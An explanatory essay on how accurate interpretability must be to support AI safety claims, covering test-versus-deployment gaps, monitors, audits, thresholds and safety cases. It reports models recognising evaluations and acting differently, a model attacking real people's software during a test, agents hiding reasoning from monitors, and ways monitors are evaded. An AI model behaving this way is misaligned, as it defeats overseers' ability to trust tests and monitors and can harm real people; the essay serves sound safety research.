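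total error = (estimate − trained model's answer) + (trained model's answer − ideal predictor's answer).

For example, suppose researchers ask what a model's average predicted risk would be if every patient's record listed asthma. The average is 6% for the ideal predictor and 7% for the trained model, which researchers estimate as 7.3% using 500 patients. The total error is 1.3 points, of which 0.3 is estimation error and 1 is model error. Averaging over more patients reduces the estimation error, but reducing the model error requires a better model. Freiesleben's thesis describes a follow-up paper that shows how to quantify the uncertainty of such estimates for two methods, one that computes averages like this one and one that measures how much a model's accuracy depends on each feature.

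Estimation error corresponds roughly to the gap between the description and the network, and model error to the gap between the network and the data. The question of what asthmatic patients' risk would be with ordinary care fails the first requirement. If the records don't include treatment, even a predictor with neither kind of error would give the wrong answer.

### Describing the data without the network

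Researchers could more easily tell where a pattern came from if they also had a description of the data that didn't depend on the network. PIBBSS suggests treating the process that generates a dataset as a physical system and using renormalization to find its structure. Researchers could then compare the features natural to the data with those they find in a network. Lauren Greenspan's roadmap proposes this comparison but doesn't carry it out.

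If a pattern appears in both the network and the data, the network probably learned it from the data, and anyone who doubts the pattern would know to investigate how people collected the data. If it appears only in the network, it might be a product of training or of the interpretability tool. If it appears only in the data, either the network did not learn it or the tool missed it.

For the pneumonia records, a simple table of death rates with and without asthma would have been a good start. Text is much harder because there is no agreed list of its features, and any method of finding them can create artifacts. For instance, an SAE can split one concept into several. If researchers used similar tools on the text and the network, they could mistake a shared artifact for agreement. Even a genuine match between the data and the network would not show that the data represent the world accurately,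 since the hospital's admission policy shaped both the pneumonia records and the model trained on them.

### Safety tests as a sample of real use

For predicting what a network will do, the gap that matters is between the inputs in its tests and the inputs it will receive in use. If the error on each input is between 0 and 1, then

average error in use ≤ average error in tests + TV,

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that tests and real use give to any one event. Suppose a description is wrong on 1% of test inputs. If 40% of test inputs involve computer code but only 10% of real ones do, TV is at least 0.3. Without further information, the researchers can't guarantee an error below 31% in use.

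Developers can make tests more varied, but a capable model may still notice differences between a test and real use. If it could always tell them apart, the total variation distance (TV) between test inputs and real inputs would be 1, and we could not use the tests to guarantee anything about its behaviour in real use.

Recent models often consider whether they are being tested. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported its findings from pre-release tests of models in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, in 96% of episodes in one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

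The 96% figure doesn't show how well Mythos 5.2 can tell tests from real use, because that also depends on how often the same suspicion arises in real use. If it arose in 1% of real conversations, the total variation distance (TV) between the two would be at least 0.95, but if it arose in 90% of them, the difference in suspicion rates would show only that TV is at least 0.06.

Models can also make the opposite mistake. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an incident in July 2026, when an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, tried to attack real people's software during one of the institute's cybersecurity tests. In simulated replications, the model often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would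 harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

Good behaviour in a test is harder to interpret, because the model may suspect it is being tested and act differently as a result. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) distinguishes awareness of being tested from invariance, which means behaving the same way regardless. In its instructions for Claude, Anthropic allows awareness but asks for invariance. To see whether awareness affected behaviour, Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools examine transcripts of Mythos 5.2's behavioural tests, and a judge score the findings. In 43% of the transcripts, the judge linked an internal representation of being tested to a concrete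 choice the model made, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. Cheema points out that Anthropic gave little indication of how large the effect was, or whether it made the model behave better or worse.

The 43% figure is open to Šekrst and Geld's objection that such a representation may only track how artificial a prompt looks. Reading what a model writes is no more reliable, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. In the institute's tests, without writing any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. No earlier model in the comparison had managed problems that would take more than about six minutes. OpenAI also found that its agents wrote much less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation of its assessment the possibility that models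 recognise tests more often than the company believes.

This weakens any explanation that researchers have checked only on test transcripts. For example, a network described as releasing a file only to authorised users might follow that rule only when it represents the situation as a test. If Mythos 5.2's 96% rate of explicit suspicion held across 1,000 transcripts, only 40 would lack a stated suspicion. If one in five of those involved an unauthorised request, eight transcripts could distinguish a rule that always applies from one that applies only in perceived tests. Even in those eight, the network might have recognised the test without writing that it had.

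The usual measures of accuracy would probably not reveal the omission, because a feature that is active in nearly every transcript hardly varies. If the feature were active in all of them, an SAE could include it in the constant it adds to every reconstruction. The description could then match every activation and output without containing a feature for "this is a test".

Researchers can suppress the suspected representation and check whether the description still predicts what the network does. This is more informative than collecting more transcripts of the same kind, though it works only if they have found the right representation. They can also check the description against records of real use, which avoids the problem of artificial prompts. But those records will contain few of the situations that most worry safety researchers, such as a chance to disable the network's own monitoring,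 and staging one would create another test.

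## How much accuracy different safety claims need

How accurate a description of a network must be depends on the claim it has to support. Suppose a description of a network that releases files leaves out what the network does when it recognises a test. An engineer using the description to track down a known bug may never notice the omission, but a company using it to argue that the network is safe could be badly wrong. The table compares four common kinds of claim.

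| Claim | Error that matters | On which inputs | Can a partial description suffice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network has a certain dangerous mechanism | Reporting a mechanism that isn't there | The inputs used to confirm it | Yes |
| A monitor picks out cases worth reviewing | Missed harmful cases and false alarms | Everything the network receives in use | Yes, if it tracks the harm reliably |
| The network will behave a certain way in a new setting | Wrong predictions of behaviour | The inputs it will meet there | Yes, if nothing it omits matters there |
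| The network has no dangerous mechanism | Missing a mechanism | Every input it could receive | Only with a limit on what the rest can do |

### Finding one dangerous mechanism

Suppose researchers suspect that an odd phrase makes the network release a file to anyone. They find a feature that is active on the phrase, send the phrase as an unauthorised user, and receive the file. When they suppress the feature and try again, the network refuses. This one case confirms their suspicion, even if they can't explain anything else about the network. The feature's label can be rough because the proof is the network's behaviour.

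False leads do little harm as long as researchers check them before acting. If one lead in 20 is real and each takes an hour to check, researchers spend about 20 hours for every mechanism they confirm.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes an exercise of this kind. A "red team" deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and several "blue teams" had to find it. More than one blue team succeeded, and some made good use of interpretability tools. The successful teams did not need to understand most of the model.

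A search that finds nothing is much harder to interpret. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden flaw, and an audit would find the flaw 15% of the time, which is about the best that Anthropic's auditor managed with a natural language autoencoder. If the audit finds nothing, the chance of a flaw falls only to

(0.1 × 0.85) / (0.1 × 0.85 + 0.9) ≈ 8.6%.

An audit that finds 95% of such flaws would lower it to about 0.6%. Ten audits with the weaker tool would lower it to 2.1%, but only if their failures were independent. If the tool cannot represent the flaw, all ten will miss it.

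### Flagging suspect cases for review

Monitors have a different problem, which is that nearly everything they look at is harmless. Suppose a monitor reads a network's activations and detects 99% of harmful messages, with false alarms on 1% of harmless ones. One message in 10,000 is harmful. Out of a million messages, 100 are harmful and the monitor catches 99 of them. It also raises 9,999 false alarms among the 999,900 harmless messages. The share of alarms that are true is

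99 / (99 + 9,999) ≈ 0.98%,

or about one in a hundred.

Whether such a monitor is useful depends on what happens after an alarm. If the system blocks the user automatically, it will block about 100 innocent people for every guilty one. If a person reviews each flagged message first, they read about 10,000 messages instead of a million and still see nearly all of the harmful ones. At $5 per review, catching each harmful message costs about $510, which is cheap if the message would have led to a serious cyberattack.

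A second check can also make the alarms more reliable. Suppose a slower, more expensive monitor checks only the messages that the first one flagged, keeps 95% of the harmful ones and discards 98% of the false alarms. About 94 harmful messages and 200 harmless ones remain, so nearly a third of the final alarms are true. This assumes that the second monitor doesn't misclassify the same messages as the first. The first monitor's alarms would also be more reliable for a riskier group of users. If one in 100 of their messages were harmful, half of its alarms would be true.

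Better detection would barely raise the share of alarms that are true, because the monitor already catches almost all harmful messages. For half the alarms to be true at the original rate of harm, its developers would have to cut false alarms from one in 100 harmless messages to about one in 10,000. They need to measure the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic, because a curated test set may contain few of the unusual but harmless messages that trigger a monitor. For example, a chemistry student's question about explosives might activate many of the same features as a bomb-maker's.

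They also need to know whether detection holds up once attackers adapt. Barez and colleagues warn that interpretability tools can fail silently, because a monitor that stops tracking its concept doesn't produce an error message. In the example, if attackers learned to evade the monitor half the time, the number of alarms would fall only from 10,098 to 10,049, and nobody would notice the problem from the count alone. Developers would have to keep testing the monitor with harmful messages, including new kinds, to see how many it caught.

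A partial description of a network can be enough for a monitor that detects harmful messages. The monitor needs a signal that accompanies such messages, but nobody has to be able to explain how the network computes or uses that signal.

### Predicting behaviour in a new setting

A company moving a network to a new job needs a description of the network that is accurate on the inputs the network will receive there. How accurate the description must be depends on how much failure the company can accept. Suppose the description predicts that the network will wrongly release a file on 0.1% of requests at a new office, and the company can accept 0.5%. The prediction can then be too low by up to 0.4 percentage points.

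Researchers could check that the description stays within this limit by comparing its predictions with the network's behavior on requests drawn at random from the new office. If the two agreed on all of about 750 requests, researchers could be 95% confident that they disagree on less than 0.4% of the office's requests.

But if the company has 750 requests from the new office and can tell which ones the network should refuse, it could count the network's mistakes. A description is most valuable when nobody can collect such a sample because the situation is rare or hasn't happened yet, but that is also when its accuracy is hardest to check. Researchers then have to argue that the mechanism they found will still determine the network's behavior. Showing that it predicts the behavior may not be enough, since some of the attention heads that predicted how small networks would treat unfamiliar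 brackets worked against the rule they predicted.

Correcting a network's behaviour also involves a prediction about new settings. One common method is steering, which adds a fixed vector to the activations to push the network towards or away from some behaviour. Barez and colleagues report that steering vectors often work less well on related tasks than on the ones researchers used to find them. A vector that reduces toxic language in standard tests may have no effect on new slang or in another language.

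The description can leave out anything that makes no difference in the new setting. If the network will be used in an office where everyone writes in English, the description doesn't need to cover how it handles French. But leaving parts out safely requires knowing which ones are irrelevant, and in the new setting the network may use parts that it hardly used in the old one.

### Showing that no dangerous mechanism exists

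Researchers can show that a network contains a dangerous mechanism by finding one example, but to show that it contains none, they have to account for everything the network could do. Barez and colleagues give the hypothetical case of a team that examines 30% of a network's computations and finds no circuit for deception, even though there could be one in the other 70%.

Real coverage may be much lower. Amodei says that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, but that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. On those figures, researchers have found at most about 3% of the concepts. A complete list would still need accurate labels. If 99.9999% of a billion labels were right, 1,000 would be wrong.

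Auditors usually save time by checking only the features that look most relevant. In another example from Barez and colleagues, a safety team checks the 1,000 features most closely related to malicious behaviour, finds that none of them causes deception, and concludes that the model is safer. But the selection would have excluded features with harmless-looking labels, which could still contribute to deception. Auditors who study a replacement model can also miss a mechanism that exists only in the original. Removing a dangerous circuit may not make the model safe if a backup pathway takes over.

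A partial description of a network can support a claim of absence if researchers also prove that the undescribed part can't change the outcome, whatever it contains. This requires a worst-case bound, and so far researchers can prove useful bounds only for small or specialised networks.

Without a bound, auditors can still make a narrower claim. Barez and colleagues recommend reporting, for example, that there was no deception circuit among the parts with the top 10% of attribution scores. This claim is easier to defend, but whoever approves the model must still decide how much to worry about the other 90%.

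### Thresholds that researchers have proposed

Few people have quantified how much accuracy is enough, and their proposals measure different things. Amodei set a goal for Anthropic that interpretability "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. The long-term aim is a kind of brain scan that would probably reveal a wide range of faults, including tendencies to lie or seek power, and Amodei expected such scans to become a key part of testing the most capable models.

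The goal doesn't define "reliably" or "most". Suppose there are five equally common kinds of problem, and a scan detects 90% of the cases of four kinds but none of the fifth. It would find 72% of all problems, which would arguably meet the goal and greatly help a team looking for faults to fix. But a clean scan would not justify claiming that a model is safe, especially if the fifth kind is deception.

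*Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (Grosse, 2024) proposes a stricter standard. It outlines how Anthropic might argue that a model is safe even if it could cause a catastrophe. ASL-4, or AI Safety Level 4, is one of the risk levels in Anthropic's policy for increasingly capable models. In the interpretability sketch, researchers identify "features of high concern", such as an intention to carry out a harmful plan. If these features are active "more than a handful of times" in use, Anthropic would withdraw the model and return to a weaker one.

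Meeting this rule's limit on alarms requires very high accuracy. Suppose a model handles 100 million messages a day and "a handful" means five. Even if the limit covered only one day, no more than one in 20 million harmless messages could activate the features. The monitor in the earlier example would raise about a million false alarms a day.

The argument also holds only if the features are active whenever the model attempts sabotage, and it is hard to see how researchers would find such features. Goldowsky-Dill points out that features of high concern must almost never be active in ordinary use, or the rule would force Anthropic to withdraw the model. But methods such as SAEs learn only features that appear in their data. Researchers would have to obtain the activations some other way, perhaps by feeding the model transcripts of harmful behaviour that it didn't write, or by altering the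 model so that it misbehaves. Even then, a real attempt at sabotage might not activate the same features.

Goldowsky-Dill thinks the problem is easier for features that are worrying only in some contexts. A model may lie harmlessly when it plays a dishonest car salesman, and a "deception" feature learned from such scenes might also be active when the model gives false assurances about computer code, though researchers would have to test this. A defender of the sketch agreed that finding features of high concern was an open problem, but suggested that a combination of features might work better than any single one, such as a harmful intention without any sign that the thought belongs to a fictional character.

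Researchers could deliberately train models to misbehave, look for the features responsible, and check whether suppressing a feature stops the misbehaviour. Critics of the sketch replied that a different set of features might produce sabotage in a real model. One forum commenter was more optimistic, and would be over 80% confident that a feature would catch any given attempt at sabotage if it proved necessary in a varied and realistic set of such models and researchers had found it without much tuning. However, the commenter doubted that researchers would find such a feature. Catching 80% of attempts would cut the risk fivefold, which is a large improvement but far from a guarantee. The outline was never official Anthropic policy, and Grosse also wrote that none of the sketches fully dealt with the risk of sabotage.

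Under a threshold proposed in another forum comment, people's understanding of almost any randomly chosen part of a network must account for 90% of the "bits of optimization" that training put into that part. Roughly, a network rebuilt from the explanations should perform as well as one trained with 90% of the original compute. For the earlier invented network, which had a loss of 3.0, the rebuilt version could have a loss of at most about 3.016, or 99.8% loss recovered. By the same measure, OpenAI's SAE for GPT-4 corresponded to 10% of the original compute.

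The comment also estimated that such an explanation for a model with a trillion weights would run to at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages. Someone who read a page every two minutes for eight hours a day would need over 800 working days to finish it. No one could hold all of that in mind, so people would need a way to query it, perhaps through another AI system whose answers they would then depend on.

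*How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a written debate between researchers from when GPT-4 was new, gives a similar number. One researcher estimated that an explanation covering less than 98% of GPT-4's performance would account for performance no better than that of its predecessor, GPT-3.5. On this scale, 0% is the performance of a baseline that uses little more than how common each word is. An explanation could therefore score 90% and cover only abilities that a weaker and safer model already had. The researcher roughly estimated that explanations of large models need to score about 99%.

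A researcher on the other side of the debate replied that GPT-4 gets a few crucial things right that GPT-3.5 gets wrong, rather than being 1% better at everything. An explanation of those few things could be valuable even if its overall score were low. For example, a good account of how a model decides to refuse a request might matter more than a good account of its grammar. But the same researcher thought that ruling out deception by listing all of a model's features would need a score of around 99.9%.

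Thresholds can also be based on how much harm people are willing to risk. *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* suggests that a company might have to keep the chance of an existential catastrophe over its lifetime below 0.25%. If the chance were 5% without audits, and finding the problem always prevented the catastrophe, audits would have to catch at least 95% of cases. If the chance were 0.5%, catching half would be enough. The required accuracy therefore depends heavily on the estimated risk without audits, which nobody knows how to measure well.

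Barez and colleagues warn that thresholds may lack a theoretical basis and will need calibrating against experience. Their warning applies to all of these numbers. One way to calibrate them would be to plant many different flaws in models and record how often an audit finds them at each level of accuracy. The result would still depend on how closely the planted flaws resemble the ones that arise in ordinary training.

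### Safety cases and the people who decide

A safety case is the document that connects an accuracy figure to a decision. Regulators have long used safety cases for aircraft, railways and nuclear plants. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) quotes the UK Ministry of Defence's definition of a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The argument must be comprehensible as well as valid.

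*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, evidence, and arguments that connect the two. Suppose the claim is that a network won't release files to unauthorised users, and the evidence is that a description of its access rule matched the network's behaviour on 99.9% of test requests. The argument has to show why the tests resemble real requests and why the mismatches on the other 0.1% are harmless. If it can't, raising the match to 99.99% may not help much.

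Lee and colleagues list seven families of evidence, including evidence about a model's mechanisms, test results, expert judgment and records of real use. They note that traditional safety cases rely on engineers understanding each component, which isn't possible for large neural networks. Developers therefore often make comparative claims, such as that an AI system is no more dangerous than the one it replaces. A comparison can still be valid despite some errors in a description, provided they affect both systems equally.

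A correct safety case is of limited use if the person who approves the system doesn't understand the case. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worry that this lack of understanding will become more common, because companies are in a hurry and AI can now write documents that look coherent whether or not anyone understands them. They propose making the decision-maker's understanding part of the evidence.

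Their method produces two documents. The first, an Understanding Basis, explains why the argument holds together, how it connects to facts, and whether it agrees with outside sources. It also lists the argument's simplifications and gives reasons why each is "true enough" for the decision. For example, "the network checks whether the user is authorised" might be true enough for an office where nobody has a reason to forge credentials, but not for a bank.

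The second document, a Personal Understanding Statement, covers the decision-maker's understanding of four subjects: the decision, the way people have framed it, the system in its setting, and the argument that the system is safe. The decision-maker has to show that they can explain each subject, reason about it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it. They also list what they don't understand and say whether it matters. An examiner might test simulatability, as experiments do with volunteers, by asking what the file-releasing network would do if someone forged a manager's signature. The examiner might also ask which result would change the decision-maker's mind.

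Barrett and colleagues tried the method on an invented robotics company that wanted an AI agent to write code for robots working alongside people. They considered the danger that the agent might be scheming against the company. They managed to write both documents and devise tests for all four subjects, and the work led them to change the system and the safety argument. But nobody has taken the tests yet, so we don't know whether people who pass make better decisions.

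Other guidance is also more specific about who an explanation is for than about how accurate it must be. In *Interpretability requirements*, written for the University of York's Assuring Autonomy International Programme, Rhys Ward asks project teams to decide what they need to explain, when, and to whom. Developers mostly need to understand a model as a whole so that they can predict and correct its failures, while users mostly need explanations of single decisions. A project that must explain accidents afterwards, perhaps for legal reasons, has different needs from one that can't allow any accidents. Ward gives no numerical threshold, and a single threshold is unlikely to suit both projects.

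*Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a partly self-driving car that fails to slow down for a cyclist. Investigators need a detailed record of how the car made its decision. The driver only needs to know, in time to brake, that the car hasn't recognised the cyclist. The investigators' record would be useless to the driver even if it were perfectly accurate. Beaudouin and colleagues would choose the level of explanation by weighing the possible harm, the audience and the law against the cost of producing it.

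### Near-complete understanding or useful tools

Researchers disagree about which of these claims interpretability should try to support. Some take an ambitious approach and seek a nearly complete account of how models work, because they think only that could rule out hidden dangers. Others take a pragmatic approach and judge a method by whether it helps with a specific safety task. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, announced that it had moved from the ambitious approach to the pragmatic one.

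The team now works on proxy tasks, which researchers can measure on today's models and which resemble problems they expect with more powerful ones. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends starting with simple methods, such as prompting a model differently or reading its written reasoning, and developing more complicated ones only when these fail.

The best evidence for this approach comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The model behaved differently when it saw signs that it was being evaluated, which made its safety results hard to interpret. Researchers found a steering vector that suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, then tested it again. They did not need to explain how the model recognised a test. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites the case because simple steering worked better than more complex methods.

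A partial description is enough here, but only for a limited claim. If the model behaves worse with the vector, researchers have found a problem. If it behaves well, the vector may have suppressed only some of the ways the model recognises tests. Adding any large vector to a model's activations can also change its behaviour, so the experiment needs a comparison with random vectors of the same size. Barez and colleagues recommend random directions as a baseline for interpretability methods in general.

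Some complicated tools have failed to outperform baselines. In a 2026 study cited by Barez and colleagues, AI agents investigating other models gained no clear advantage from activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations. But new methods can pass the pragmatic test, as natural language autoencoders did when they helped Anthropic's auditor find a hidden motive.

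Nanda has also given up on the stronger claims. In a 2025 interview, *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, he sees no realistic way to understand models well enough to give the robust guarantees that some people want, but thinks the field has already produced things useful for safety. The interviewer, Robert Wiblin, summarises Nanda's view as "probably dead" for the most ambitious version of the field.

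One argument for the ambitious approach is that the pragmatic approach's collection of useful tools can't show that a model has no hidden aims if it might hide them from every test. According to Barez and colleagues, Leo Gao, who argues for the ambitious approach, plans to start with loose measures of how faithful and complete explanations are and adopt stricter ones as methods improve. Gao accepts that current tools are far from the coverage this would need.

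There is also some evidence that models have a structure people can understand. *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a debate among researchers, discusses an attention head in GPT-2 that lowers the probability of repeating a word from earlier in the text. When researchers restricted the head to this job, it kept 77% of its effect on the model's predictions over ordinary text. When they restricted it to a more specific account of how it does the job, it kept only 30% to 40%. For heads that continue repeated patterns, two of the debaters guessed that a strict version of the rule would account for only 10% to 20%. One side took these results as a sign that models are not hopelessly messy. The other pointed out that explaining half is far short of explaining 99%, and that researchers had chosen the parts that were easiest to explain.

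More complete accounts exist for small networks. The account of the networks that combined group elements showed that some worked differently from the rest, which a test of usefulness on one task might have missed. Nobody has produced a comparable account of a large language model.

A reply to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* defends basic research by arguing that nobody could have predicted how the most important breakthroughs would be useful, and that even Newton and Darwin would have failed to predict how their theories would change the world. This is a reasonable argument for funding some research without an immediate use. It doesn't help to choose which research to fund, because most projects without an immediate use don't lead to important breakthroughs.

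The two sides disagree more about what to do with the evidence than about the evidence itself. Both accept that current explanations are too incomplete to rule out a dangerous mechanism. Barez and colleagues would generally let developers release models that meet rigorously defined practical thresholds, with exceptions for high-stakes uses. But people would most like a guarantee for those high-stakes uses, and the pragmatic side doesn't expect interpretability to provide one.

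### Interpretability in actual safety assessments

Developers' assessments have relied on interpretability much less than Grosse's sketch did. In October 2025, Anthropic (2025) finished its *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which assessed the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4 acting against its developers' wishes. Anthropic said it had never prepared a complete case of this kind, and knew of none from other leading developers. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report.

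The report was a rehearsal, and Opus 4's release didn't depend on it, because Anthropic had already decided that the model was below the capability threshold at which its policy would require such a case. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (2025), Anthropic's Samuel Bowman said that the work took six months, drew on hundreds of people and identified nine representative routes to catastrophe. The team found that the usual plan, which argues separately about a model's capability, its alignment and the controls around it, was inadequate for current models. Real deployments also had constraints that nobody had anticipated in hypothetical exercises.

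Developers also publish system cards, which describe a new model and the results of its safety tests. In 2026, Anthropic used interpretability to examine its own behavioural tests of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos 5.2, and found signs that both models recognised when they were being tested. For Mythos 5.2, a judge linked these signs to the model's choices in 43% of transcripts. A partial description can support these findings because they are claims that something is present. The findings are also reasons to trust the behavioural tests less.

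The results don't show that the model behaved the same way in the other 57% of transcripts as it would outside tests. The judge found no such link in them, but the model's choices may still have depended on being tested. If the method detected only 60% of real cases and never gave a false alarm, the true share of transcripts with this link would be 0.43 / 0.6, or about 72%. To use the remaining transcripts as evidence of how the model behaves outside tests, Anthropic would need to know how often its method misses a real effect. It could estimate this by training models to change their behaviour during tests in known ways and counting how many of those changes the investigator found.
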